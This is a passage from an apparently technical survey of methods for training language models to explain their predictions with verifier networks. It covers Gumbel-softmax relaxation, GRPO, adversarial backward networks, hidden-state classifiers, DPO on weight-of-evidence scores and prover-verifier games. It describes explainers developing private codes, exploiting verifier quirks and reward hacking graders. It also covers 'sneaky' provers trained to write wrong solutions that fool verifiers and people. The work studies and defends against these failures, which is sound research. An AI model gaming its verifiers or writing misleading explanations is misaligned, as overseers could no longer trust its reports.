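Another approach replaces the sampled word with a smooth approximation. Jang and colleagues start from a known way of sampling a word, which is to add random noise to the log probability of every word and take the word with the highest total. They then replace "take the highest" with a softmax, which turns the totals into weights that sum to 1. Lowering a temperature setting concentrates the weight on the word with the highest total. If three words have totals of 1, 0.5 and −0.2, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 0.52, 0.32 and 0.16, while a temperature of 0.1 gives the first word 0.993. The verifier receives a blend of the words in these proportions, so backpropagation can run from the verifier's score through the blend to the explainer. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) introduced the same relaxation independently.

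At high temperatures the gradients are steady, but the blend doesn't resemble any one word. Lowering the temperature brings the blend closer to a real word but makes the gradients vary much more. Jang and colleagues usually start at a high temperature and lower it during training. They trained a network that makes a series of random ten-way choices to complete the bottom half of a handwritten digit from the top half. The loss was 59.0 with their method and 73.1 with REINFORCE. Kanehira and Harada used the relaxation to choose ten example images from a large pool while training the explainer, the image selector and the verifier together.

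Blends have two disadvantages for written explanations. The verifier must accept them as input, so the developer needs access to its internals and a vocabulary that both networks share. A blend can also carry information that the printed text doesn't. Weights of 0.52, 0.32 and 0.16 print the same word as weights of 0.52, 0.16 and 0.32, but a verifier could learn to treat the first as "contradiction" and the second as "neutral". Developers who train with blends should therefore measure recoverability on the printed text. A variant called *straight-through* prevents this leak by passing the real word to the verifier and using the blend only to calculate the gradient, but the gradient is then calculated as if the verifier had received the blend.

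### Comparing explanations within a group

Recent systems that train language models to explain themselves often use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It is a descendant of REINFORCE with a different baseline. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. GRPO instead samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares them with one another:

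advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the explainer writes four explanations for the stick pair, and the reward for each is the verifier's probability of contradiction. The rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 0.35 and 0.35. Their mean is 0.6, and the advantages are 1.19, 0.79, −0.99 and −0.99. Training makes the first two explanations more likely and the others less likely. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, every word in an output receives the same advantage, and the method often needs far more samples per prompt than its predecessors. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt. Two further terms limit the damage from a misleading reward. One restricts how far a single update can shift a word's probability, and the other penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

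Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in verifier scores. If two explanations score 0.98 and two score 0.97, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if they had scored 0.9 and 0.1. Once most explanations pass the check, the explainer may learn mainly from small quirks of the verifier. If the reward is pass or fail and every explanation passes, all advantages are zero and the verifier provides no training signal.

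### Freezing or updating the verifier

A frozen verifier provides a fixed target, but as the explainer changes, its sentences can drift from the text the verifier was trained on, making the scores less reliable. *DeepSeekMath* describes the same problem with reward models and explores retraining them on the policy model's latest outputs, mixed with 10% of older data.

Updating a backward verifier makes a private code more likely. If the explainer happens to write an irrelevant sentence slightly more often for contradictions, the verifier learns the association and rewards it, so the explainer writes the sentence even more often.

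### Early designs with a fixed target

The simplest design freezes the verifier. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) uses this design to explain a classifier that sorts bird photographs into 200 species. The explainer receives the image and the predicted species, and writes a sentence such as "this is a black bird with a red eye and a pointy black beak". One part of its loss trains it to imitate human descriptions of the same photographs. The other part uses REINFORCE, with a reward equal to the probability that the verifier, a sentence classifier, assigns to the true species given only the generated sentence.

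The sentence classifier, trained on human descriptions, named the right species for 22% of new descriptions, compared with 0.5% for guessing. The score was low partly because the people who wrote the descriptions were not trying to identify the species, and a description like "a white bird with grey wings" fits many species. The classifier was still accurate enough to train the explainer.

Adding the reward raised the CIDEr score, which measures overlap with human descriptions and gives extra weight to rare phrases, from 44.7 to 56.7. The researchers also compared each generated sentence with the human descriptions of all 200 species, and the right species ranked 13th on average with the reward and 18th without it. Two experienced birdwatchers then ranked sentences from five systems for 91 photographs. The full system had the best average rank, 2.78, but the version without the reward was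 close behind at 2.97. A version with the reward that did not receive the species as input had the second-highest CIDEr score but the worst average rank from the birdwatchers, 3.22. The reward clearly changed the text, but it helped expert readers much less than the automatic scores suggest.

The sentence classifier identified the species from 59.13% of the full system's sentences, against 22.32% for a system that only described the image. It was much more accurate on the generated sentences than on human ones. Some of this advantage must be real, because the explainer had learned to mention distinguishing marks such as the bronzed cowbird's red eye. Some may come from phrases that the classifier happened to score highly, and the accuracy figure doesn't separate the two effects. Hendricks and colleagues called the classifier an unfair metric for this reason and relied on other measures.

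They aimed only for "justification" explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits the network's output, and not for "introspection" explanations, which would describe how the network reached that output. The justifications could still be wrong. When they told the explainer that a cliff swallow was a painted bunting, a brightly coloured bird, it described colours that were not in the photograph. The follow-up paper *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) splits each explanation into phrases such as "bird is black" and uses a separate model to check whether each phrase matches the image.

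*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies much the same method to a current language model. Its 8-billion-parameter model judges whether a document supports a claim and explains its verdict. Training uses GRPO, with one point for a correct verdict, one for correct formatting and one for an explanation that leads a frozen verifier to the correct verdict. The verifier is an ordinary copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that reads the document and the claim as well as the explanation. Removing the explanation reward lowered the average quality score that GPT-4.1 gave the explanations from 90.4 to 84.7, and the accuracy measure (macro-F1) from 86.4 to 85.7.

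Si and colleagues also used the model to filter the initial training data, discarding every explanation that did not raise the model's confidence in the true label. Omitting this filter lowered the explanation score slightly more than omitting the reward did, to 83.4. Filtering needs no gradient through sampled text, so it is worth trying first.

In both systems the verifier has to recover the *true* answer. If the model in *FaithLens* wrongly decides that a document supports a claim, but its explanation points to the opposite verdict, it loses the point for the verdict and still gets the one for the explanation. The reward therefore encourages explanations that lead a reader to the right answer, even when the model's own answer is wrong. GPT-4.1 scored only explanations of correct verdicts, so the quality scores leave out these mismatches. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation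 Faithfulness* (2026) instead uses GRPO to reward a model for mentioning a factor exactly when changing that factor would change its decision, which doesn't require recovering an answer from the explanation.

### Comparing generated explanations with human ones

In *Towards Explainable NLP*, Liu, Yin and Wang (2018) added the predictor's output to the training signal. Their main dataset consists of long product reviews, each with an overall rating and three short comments (good points, bad points and a neutral summary). The predictor reads the review and outputs a rating, and the explainer generates the three comments. The verifier is a classifier that they first trained to predict the rating from human-written comments.

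They compare three probabilities, all for the true rating. The predictor assigns p_pred after reading the review, the verifier assigns p_gold after reading the human comments, and it assigns p_gen after reading the generated comments. The "explanation factor" adds up two distances:

explanation factor = |p_gen − p_gold| + |p_gen − p_pred|

The training loss for each example is the ordinary loss, for the rating and the comments together, multiplied by 1 plus this factor. Suppose the predictor gives the true rating a probability of 0.6, and the verifier gives it 0.8 from the human comments. If the verifier gives it only 0.3 from the generated comments, the factor is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the example's loss is multiplied by 1.8. If the verifier gives it 0.7, the factor is 0.2 and the loss is multiplied by 1.2. This partly avoids the sampling problem, because examples with mismatched comments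 get more weight in training even if no gradient passes through the factor.

Accuracy on the product reviews rose from 42.58% to 43.67%. The verifier reached 46.73% from human comments alone, so these short comments predicted the rating better than the full review did. On a set of airline reviews, where the explanations were five ratings for aspects such as seats and food, accuracy rose from 38.06% to 39.20% with one type of network and from 37.06% to 39.02% with another. Crowd workers compared the comments generated by the old and new systems for 100 products that both had rated correctly. They preferred the new system's comments in 51.37% of judgements and the old system's in 42.38%.

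These gains are modest, and the factor compares only probabilities of the true rating. If the true rating is 3 stars and the predictor and the verifier both give it a probability of 0.1, the second distance is zero, even if the predictor chooses 5 stars and the comments suggest 1 star. The check is weakest for wrong predictions, where a mismatch between explanation and prediction would be most informative.

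### Training the verifier against the explainer

Each of these verifiers was first trained on human text. The unreliable rewards that Pan and colleagues warn of arise when a backward network trains on a generator's bland output. In their dialogue task, a forward network writes a reply and a backward network tries to recover the remark that prompted it. If the forward network often replies "I don't know", the backward network trains on few informative replies. When the forward network then writes a specific reply, the backward network may fail to recover the right remark, in which case the reward is no higher than for "I don't know".

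They measured this by scoring how similar the recovered remarks were to the real ones, based on word meanings. A backward network trained only on human conversations scored 0.809 when it read generated replies and 0.812 when it read human replies. After further training on generated replies, it scored 0.807 on generated replies and 0.805 on human ones. The order reversed, as they predicted, but the differences are tiny.

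Their solution borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates data and another learns to tell it from real data. Write s for the remark, t for the human reply and t′ for a generated one. The two networks have different goals:

forward network maximises: log p(t | s) + average of log q(s | t′)

backward network maximises: log q(s | t) − average of log q(s | t′)

The forward network learns to imitate human replies and to write replies from which the backward network can recover the remark. The backward network learns to recover the remark from human replies and to fail on generated ones. To earn a reward, the forward network's replies must resemble informative human replies closely enough for the backward network to recover the remark from them too.

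Adversarial training is known to be unstable. If the objective used log probabilities, the backward network could also improve it without limit by pushing the probability of the remark given a generated reply toward zero. Pan and colleagues therefore use plain probabilities and clip the backward network's weights to a narrow range after each update. They prove that under a restriction of this kind, the backward network's objective measures the Wasserstein distance between human and generated replies, which is roughly the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other. They also reduce the penalty for generated replies that closely match the human reply. The forward network learns by REINFORCE, with the average reward as a baseline.

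After this training, the backward network scored 0.776 on generated replies and 0.820 on human ones. Human judges preferred the adversarially trained version's replies in 54% of comparisons and the non-adversarial version's in 28%. English-to-German translation improved from 26.9 to 28.2 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human translations.

The adversarial reward is harder to interpret as an amount of information. A high score still shows that the text contains information, but this backward network is trained to recover less from generated text than it could, so a low score may reflect that training rather than missing information.

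### The regulariser in MPII

In MPII, Liu and colleagues use this method for input recovery. The remark becomes the input x, which is the premise and hypothesis, and the reply becomes a label together with an explanation. With y* and e* for the human label and explanation, and ŷ and e for the generated ones, the goals are:

forward network maximises: log p(y*, e* | x) + average of log q(x | ŷ, e)

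backward network maximises: log q(x | y*, e*) − average of log q(x | ŷ, e) − average of log q(x | y*, e)

The last term is new. It gives the backward network the true label paired with a generated explanation, and trains the network to fail on that pair too. Liu and colleagues added these pairs to strengthen the connection between explanations and predictions. No other term in the regulariser pairs a label with an explanation from a different source.

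The connection is weaker than intended. When the predictor is right, as it is in about seven out of eight test cases, the true and predicted labels are the same, so the new pair duplicates one that the backward network already treats as negative. When the predictor is wrong, the new pair is mismatched. If the predictor labels the stick pair neutral and the explainer writes "An adult can hold a stick while walking away", the backward network learns to fail when given that sentence with the label contradiction. But the preceding term also trains it to fail when given the same sentence with the label neutral, even though the sentence fits that label. No term in the objective trains the backward network to score a generated explanation higher with its own label than with another, so it can learn what a matching label and explanation look like only from the human examples.

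MPII also connects the label and explanation through its architecture. The network updates its label as it writes each word, and the updated label influences the next word. The label after the last word is the final prediction. Liu and colleagues plot this process for an example where the premise has a couple standing on a pier and the hypothesis has them hugging in a park. The label stays between neutral and contradiction until the network writes "does not", then moves to contradiction. They take this sensitivity as a demonstration of faithfulness. But a single internal vector produces both the next word and the change in the label, and the network has access to the premise and hypothesis throughout. The plot would look the same if the network had determined the label from the input and then generated words to match. Editing the words and checking whether the label changes would distinguish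 the two cases.

### What the regulariser changed

Liu and colleagues trained versions of their system with and without the regulariser. "Transformer" here means a network trained from scratch, and BART is a pretrained language model. The researchers did not train the systems on MultiNLI or SICK-E, two other inference datasets.

| Measure | Without regulariser | With regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI accuracy, Transformer | 86.47% | 87.32% |
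| SNLI accuracy, BART | 89.79% | 91.85% |
| Commonsense question answering, BART | 52.83% | 60.21% |
| MultiNLI accuracy, Transformer | 56.42% | 58.73% |
| SICK-E accuracy, Transformer | 53.84% | 56.54% |
| Critic-Score on SNLI, Transformer | 92.09 | 95.93 |
| Human rating: fits a correct prediction (1–5) | 4.01 | 4.17 |
| Human rating: fits a wrong prediction (1–5) | 4.12 | 4.38 |
| Human rating: right label from explanation alone (1–5) | 4.33 | 4.57 |

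Every figure improves, although the results don show how much they would vary between training runs. On SNLI, most of the gain came from the architecture, which added 6.35 percentage points to a plain Transformer's 80.12% accuracy, while the regulariser added another 0.85. The regulariser mattered most for commonsense questions, where the system without it scored below an earlier system's 58.15%. These accuracy gains are useful in themselves, but a more accurate predictor does not necessarily have more faithful explanations.

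The Critic-Score is meant to measure fidelity directly. It comes from a separate classifier that reads an input, a label and an explanation, and decides whether they belong together. The classifier's positive training examples are human explanations with their own inputs and labels. For each negative example, Liu and colleagues kept the input and label but swapped in a human explanation from another pair with the same premise or the same hypothesis. The classifier got 97% of its test examples right.

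Two features of this classifier limit what we can conclude from its score. First, its architecture is similar to that of the backward network, and both learned from human explanations in the same datasets, so it may favour the same features that the regulariser had already trained the explainer to produce. Second, the explanations in the negative examples always come from a different pair of sentences, so the classifier could often detect them because they mention things that are not in the input, without considering the label. The negative examples never included an explanation of the right pair that argues for the wrong label, which is the mismatch that matters most for a backward verifier.

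In the published examples, explanations also repeat more of the input when the regulariser is used. The mutual-information calculation predicts this side effect, since the reward is for rebuilding the input. In one example, the premise describes a family enjoying the feel of ocean waves on their feet, and the hypothesis places them in a restaurant. Without the regulariser, the explanation said that the family could not be "at the beach" and in a restaurant at once, which takes a small inference. With the regulariser, "at the beach" became "feeling ocean waves", which repeats the premise. Another example asks what people aim to do at work. The system without the regulariser answered that "people want to complete job", and the system with it wrote "what people aim to do at work is to complete job", which repeats more of the question without adding to the reason. A few examples cannot establish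 a trend, but a developer who uses input recovery should check how much of the input the explanations copy.

The human ratings are better evidence of fidelity. Four annotators rated 300 e-SNLI examples without knowing which system had produced them, and they rated explanations of wrong predictions separately. An explanation has to argue for the wrong label to fit a wrong prediction, so fluent writing and knowledge of the right answer are not enough for a high rating. The regulariser raised the rating for these explanations from 4.12 to 4.38 on e-SNLI and from 4.13 to 4.39 on commonsense questions, so the explanations evidently became more compatible with the labels the system chose.

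But the annotators and the Critic-Score classifier judged only the finished text, without any information about how the system arrived at a label. Both could have given full marks to a good argument for a label that the predictor had chosen by a shortcut.

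## Choosing the verifier: what it reads, how strong it is and what it is trained against

The verifiers described so far read finished text, which may not show how the predictor reached its label, so a developer might prefer a verifier that reads the predictor's internal activity. The developer also has to decide whether the verifier should be a separate network or the predictor itself, how capable to make it, and whether to train it against deliberately misleading explanations.

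### Reading text or hidden states

At each word position, a language model computes vectors of numbers called *hidden states*, which it uses to predict the next word. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small language models so that a simple classifier could recover a fact from the hidden states of a rationale. Each training example contains a problem, a written rationale and a short claim, and an external program determines the correct claim. In one task, the problem is a theorem with a candidate proof, the claim is either that the proof works or that it doesn't, and the external program is Lean, a proof checker.

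The classifier averages the hidden states over the rationale and applies a single linear layer. Training minimises

total loss = next-word loss + λ₁ × claim loss + λ₂ × (−log g(v | h))

Here v is the program's verdict, h is the averaged hidden state, and g(v | h) is the probability the classifier assigns to that verdict. The claim loss trains the model to write the right claim, and the last term is the "consistency loss". Hidden states vary smoothly with the model's weights, so the gradient can pass from the classifier into the model without the sampling problem that complicates training on text. The classifier works like a backward verifier, except that it recovers the program's verdict, which may differ from the model's own prediction.

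For the proof task, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, on 1,000 examples and tested it on 200.

| What the classifier trained on | Classifier's accuracy | Accuracy of the model's own claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no consistency loss) | 51.0% | 52.5% |
| Hidden states of the rationale | 100% | 64.0% |
| Hidden states of the proof | 100% | 91.5% |
| Hidden states of the wrong part of the text | 52.0% | 54.0% |
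| Random verdicts | 41.0% | 77.5% |

A classifier trained on the rationale recovered Lean's verdict every time, while the controls did about as well as guessing. When working proofs were paired with rationales for rejection, and broken proofs with rationales for acceptance, the classifier trained on the rationale always gave the verdict that matched the rationale, and the classifier trained on the proof always gave the one that matched the proof.

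Perfect recovery was easy to achieve, though, because the rationales for working and broken proofs came from separate fixed sets of sentences, so the wording alone identified the verdict. As the last column of the table shows, the model whose rationale states yielded the verdict 100% of the time wrote the right claim only 64.0% of the time, less often than the model trained on random verdicts. Its hidden states contained the verdict, but the model often did not use it when it wrote its claim.

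The run without the consistency loss is also a weak baseline. In a similar experiment on the board game Go, the classifier identified which of ten ranges a position's win probability fell in with 81.1% accuracy when the model was trained with the loss and 25.1% without it. But the classifier was not trained in the second run, so it would have done badly whatever the hidden states contained. A fairer comparison would train a new classifier on each model's frozen hidden states.

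Ananthula and Kumarappan tested more than recovery, using an artificial task with eight possible claims and a two-layer model. They used *activation patching*, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. They ran the model on a text with a rationale for claim B, but replaced that rationale's hidden states with those saved from a rationale for claim A. When they did this after the first layer, models trained with the consistency loss switched to claim A in 73% to 89% of cases, compared with 31% for a model trained without it. This is causal evidence that the rationale's hidden states affect the claim, which recovery scores alone can't provide. However, the task is tiny, and because the experiment replaced hidden states, it doesn't show that the written words had the same effect.

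In the code task, the explanation's hidden states encoded facts that its text got wrong. The model reads a short program, writes an explanation, and states facts such as the program's running time and the type of algorithm. The classifier recovered 98.6% of twelve such facts from the explanation's hidden states, compared with 28.6% without the consistency loss. The explanations were fluent but described other programs. For a program that sorts a list by repeatedly selecting the smallest element, the model stated the right running time in its structured claim, but its explanation was "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass". In a controlled re-run, only about 18% of the explanations gave the right running time, compared with 33% for guessing among three options.

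The researchers had deliberately trained the model to write explanations that did not match the code, so the experiment shows that the consistency loss does not correct bad explanations. It can't show that the loss makes explanations worse. Raising the loss's weight from 1 to 10,000 made no difference, because the classifier learned its task in the first pass through the data, leaving almost no gradient for the weight to scale. Starting from a pretrained GPT-2 instead of random weights did not help either. All these models are far smaller than current ones, but a larger model would have the same objective, which never rewards it for the words it writes.

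The words can go unchecked because a hidden state contains information about the preceding text, including the input, as well as the word at its position. Another experiment, on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, demonstrates this. The researchers kept a claim's wording fixed, swapped the evidence before it, and gave the classifier only the claim's hidden states. In a model trained from scratch, the classifier's output changed to fit the new evidence in 96% of cases. Since the wording was the same, the classifier must have recovered the evidence from the hidden states. Similarly, a classifier could infer from the hidden states of "The adult is wearing black" that the label is contradiction, even though a person who reads the sentence learns nothing about the label.

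Blocking the direct route from input to claim doesn't solve this. In one version of the code task, the claims could draw only on the explanation's positions, but the classifier still recovered everything because those positions already contained the information from the code. Recovery fell to 69.7% when the classifier received the model's probabilities for each word of the explanation, which are closer to the text. It rose to 80.8% when the researchers also stopped training the model to write the explanations properly, but the model then produced something close to a private code, with no readable text.

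A classifier on hidden states is therefore a useful diagnostic. It takes little compute, trains easily and can detect when a model's internal activity lacks the relevant information. But to check what people will read, the verifier has to receive the printed text, which makes training noisier. Ananthula and Kumarappan themselves recommend reinforcement learning on the text the model produces.

### A separate network or the model's own probabilities

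A verifier that reads text can be a separate network, or it can be the predictor itself, with the developer measuring how much the explanation changes the predictor's answer. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) uses the predictor itself. In that paper, models decide whether a hotel or product review is truthful or deceptive and then explain the decision. In one example, GPT-4 cited heavy use of positive language to explain both why a review was truthful and why it was deceptive, so the explanation cannot show why the model chose one answer over the other.

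They measure this with the *weight of evidence*, the logarithm of how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under its opposite. For a question q, a predicted answer a and an explanation e, the model's probabilities M give

C(e) = log [M(e | q, a) / M(e | q, not a)]

Bayes' rule turns this into a comparison of the model's odds with and without the explanation:

C(e) = log [M(a | q, e) / M(not a | q, e)] − log [M(a | q) / M(not a | q)]

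Zhao and Daumé use the second form because a language model's probability for a whole passage depends on the passage's length and is less reliable than its probability for a one-word answer. The two forms are equal only if the model's answers to different prompts obey Bayes' rule, and there is no guarantee that they do.

Suppose the model gives "deceptive" a probability of 0.8 after reading the review, and 0.95 after reading the review and the explanation. With natural logarithms, the score is 2.94 − 1.39, or 1.56. If the probability falls to 0.6 instead, the score is 0.41 − 1.39, or −0.98. The score is negative because the explanation lowered the probability, even though "deceptive" is still more likely than not. This score is close to the usable version of added information, except that one model replaces both verifiers.

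Zhao and Daumé call an explanation consistent if it scores above 2 and inconsistent if it scores below zero. They first fine-tuned three models to classify reviews, and the models reached F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 93 to 94 out of 100. Of the explanations, 61.7% from Yi-1.5, 75.4% from Llama-2 and 85.6% from Mistral were inconsistent.

These figures may overstate the problem. If a model is 99% sure of its answer before it reads the explanation and 95% sure afterwards, the score is −1.65, even if the explanation is a reasonable argument for the answer. The researchers had fine-tuned the models to answer straight after the review, so inserting almost any text before the answer might reduce their confidence. Scoring irrelevant sentences the same way would measure this effect. The score also depends on the prompt's wording. Across three versions, the rank correlation between scores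 was moderate, with confidence intervals from 0.21–0.33 for the least similar pair to 0.52–0.60 for the most similar, where 1 would mean the same ranking.

The researchers trained the model on the score using *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). The model wrote 80 explanations for each review and prediction. The researchers ranked them by score and paired explanations from the top 5% or 10% with explanations from the bottom. DPO then makes the higher-scoring explanation in each pair more likely and the lower-scoring one less likely, relative to the original model. This requires no gradient through the sampled text and no new samples during training.

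Zhao and Daumé report gains in consistency of 43.1% to 292.3%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because each is the gain divided by the absolute value of a starting score that is often negative. The average scores, which they plot for each model, are clearer. The table also gives the results of their faithfulness test, in which a "student" model learns to predict the original model's answers.

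| Model and reviews | Average score before DPO | Average score after DPO | Student's F1 without explanations | Student's F1 with original explanations | Student's F1 with DPO explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, hotels | −5.6 | −0.5 | 55.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| Llama-2, hotels | −3.9 | 2.7 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| Yi-1.5, hotels | 1.3 | 5.1 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, products | −6.5 | −3.7 | 83.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
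| Llama-2, products | −4.4 | −1.8 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Yi-1.5, products | −1.7 | 0.1 | 67.8 | 75.5 | 85.2 |

Mistral's 43.1% gain was on product reviews, where its average explanation still counted against the prediction after training. Yi-1.5's 292.3% gain was on hotel reviews, but was smaller in absolute terms than Llama-2's gain on the same reviews. Only two of the six averages ended above the threshold of 2. DPO can only promote explanations that the model already writes, and even Mistral's best samples for hotel reviews averaged −2.1.

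In the student test, each student trained on 10 or 20 reviews with the original model's answers and explanations, then predicted that model's answers on new reviews. It received no explanations for the new reviews, so it could not read the answers off an explanation. Explanations from the DPO models improved the student's F1 by 1.5 to 9.7 points over the original explanations. This is better evidence than a higher consistency score because it tests whether the explanations contain information that applies to other cases.

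But the original models were nearly always right, so a student could predict their answers by learning to recognise deceptive reviews. An explanation that taught the task well would improve the student's score even if the original model had used other cues. Scoring the student separately on reviews that the original model got wrong would help to show whether the explanations taught the student the task or how the model made its predictions. Zhao and Daumé claim only that consistency is necessary for faithfulness, and their results are compatible with that.

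Using the predictor's own probabilities means the developer doesn't have to train a verifier, and the score reflects how this predictor responds to evidence, including evidence that people would not recognise as a reason. But the verifier then shares every quirk of the predictor. If the predictor treats the word "nothing" as a sign of contradiction, an explainer can raise its score for contradictions by putting "nothing" in the explanation, whatever the sentence says. In Parfenova's chess experiment, GPT-4.1-mini recovered its own moves from its explanations far more often than other models did, which suggests a similar risk.

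A separate verifier with different training is less likely to share such quirks. It can also work when the predictor's probabilities are unavailable, as with many commercial models. A reasonable compromise is to train on the predictor's own probabilities when they are available and evaluate with a separate network.

### Training against a sneaky opponent

With either kind of verifier, the explanations may be written to pass its check rather than to be correct. *Prover-verifier games*, introduced in 2021, address this by training the verifier on outputs designed to fool it. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test with language models. It aimed for "legibility", meaning solutions that people can easily check.

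A large model, the prover, solves school mathematics problems in writing. A much smaller model, the verifier, reads the problem and the solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using known answers and solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning to play two roles, which a prompt assigns. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that do.

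In the next round, the verifier trains on the sneaky solutions, so the same trick no longer works. Both models restart from their original weights each round and train on separate sets of problems. Ideally, the verifier accepts every solution from the helpful prover and rejects every incorrect one.

The researchers then gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected about 16,000 judgements. Training the prover only to get the right answer made its solutions hard to follow, and people made nearly twice as many errors judging them as judging less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). After the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original model's, and the prover kept about half the accuracy gain from training for right answers alone.

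People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions as the rounds went on. This result comes from a flawed pilot study, in which 10 people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it. If the result holds, the game also produces a model that is good at misleading people.

The verifier in this game judges whether a solution is correct. It does not recover a prediction, and the solution it reads already ends with the answer. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a reader check a solution without knowing how the model reasoned, from explainability, which concerns that reasoning. When the predictor is wrong, a backward verifier should reward an explanation that supports the mistaken label, while a correctness verifier should reject it. Training against a correctness verifier would therefore discourage clear explanations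 of mistakes, which a person debugging the predictor needs most.

The idea of an opponent can still apply, but the opponent needs a different goal. It should try to make the backward verifier recover the predicted label from a sentence that gives no reason for it, such as "The adult is dressed in black". The verifier would learn to assign equal probability to each label when given such a sentence. This training requires someone to decide which sentences give no reason, just as the mathematics game requires known answers.

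The form of the reward matters too. Kirchner and colleagues tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's score only when the solution's correctness matched the prover's role. The helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, and a very small classifier could tell them apart. The researchers suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the style instead of looking for errors. They had more success with a reward that penalised every solution with a below-average verifier score, whichever role produced it. The backward network in MPII can take the same shortcut and do well by detecting machine-written text.

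Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to remove the loss in accuracy, which they put at about 20 percentage points in the earlier experiment (60% instead of 80%). They first trained a solver to get the right answer and then froze it. A second model, the translator, had to rewrite the solver's solution in a form that is easy to check, without changing the answer. The translator resembles an explainer attached to a frozen predictor.

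On a test of 1,024 school mathematics problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. Kim and Lee's version of the original game reached only 22.3%, although they note that it gave the prover no room to reason before writing its proof, which may account for some of the difference. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee call this "faithfulness", but it means only that the two answers match, and the translation may reach the answer by different steps. They didn't test the translations with people, so it isn't known whether people find them easier to check.

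### How strong the verifier should be

Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's size and found that the game worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. When the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become harder to fool. They suggest that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they had not tuned the settings for each size.

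Within the range that worked, larger verifiers were harder to exploit. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack the verifiers from each round. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. Two of the three kinds of attack still worked until round 4 when the verifier had only a thousandth of the prover's compute.

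Studies of other tasks also favour strong verifiers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two models as graders of medical and science answers. The weaker grader agreed with a panel of reference models in 76% to 82% of cases, and the stronger one in 92%. On an independent medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the stronger grader was still improving when training ended.

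*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) rewarded a small model for replies to which a second model assigned high probability. With the largest available second model, the trained model's replies beat the untrained model's in 70.0% of comparisons, and gains generally rose with the second model's size. A second model with random weights still produced a win rate of 55.8%, where 50% would mean no change. Some improvement can therefore come from the training procedure alone, so a verifier with random weights is a worthwhile control.

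For a backward verifier, though, greater strength has two drawbacks. A strong verifier can fill in steps the explanation leaves out, so the explainer may learn to write hints that people cannot follow. If the verifier also reads the input, a strong one may recover the prediction from the input regardless of the explanation. Si and colleagues chose a "novice" verifier for a similar reason, since an explanation that helps a novice reach the right answer should be clear and informative.

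A practical approach is to choose the weakest verifier that can reliably follow good explanations. The developer can test candidates on human explanations before training. On the stick pair, a suitable verifier should predict contradiction from the worker's sentence, predict neutral from an argument for neutral, and assign no label a high probability when the explanation is about black clothing. If the verifier also reads the input, it should be much less accurate without an explanation than with one.

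Even an error-free verifier cannot fix a badly designed reward. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) trained models to explain an access-control policy's decisions by listing just enough features of each request to settle the decision. A program could check these explanations exactly, so the verifier made no errors. The models still learned to include unnecessary features when the reward put too much weight on settling the decision.

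### Freezing, co-training, ensembles and held-out verifiers

A frozen verifier is the safest starting point, because it can't learn a private code together with the explainer. The explainer can still find and exploit the verifier's fixed weaknesses. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for convincing a fixed verifier, the prover's accuracy could fall below 20% within a round. A developer should therefore limit how far the explainer can move from its starting point, and stop training when independent scores no longer improve.

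If the explanations drift too far from the text the verifier was trained on, it needs further training. It is better to update the verifier in separate rounds, because a private code is most likely to develop when it is updated after every batch. As precautions, the mathematics game suggests restarting the verifier from its original weights, including explanations from earlier rounds, and training the two networks on different inputs.

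These precautions are not enough if the verifier keeps learning from the predictor's labels. If the explainer writes about black clothing for every contradiction, a restarted verifier will learn that code from the new data as easily as the old one did. The developer can instead have people, or a model that took no part in training, judge which label each explanation supports, with "none" as an option. A verifier trained on those judgments learns which label an explanation supports, so the explainer gets no reward for using the code.

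Using an ensemble of verifiers makes the weaknesses of any one of them harder to exploit. Suppose three verifiers read the sentence about black clothing and give contradiction probabilities of 0.95, 0.35 and 0.33. Averaging them gives a reward of 0.54, which is above the one-third expected from guessing, while taking the minimum gives only 0.33. The minimum is stricter, but one weak verifier can then give good explanations a low reward. The verifiers should also come from different model families, because models that learned from similar data may share weaknesses. None of the experiments above trained an explainer against several backward verifiers, so the case for an ensemble rests on this reasoning.

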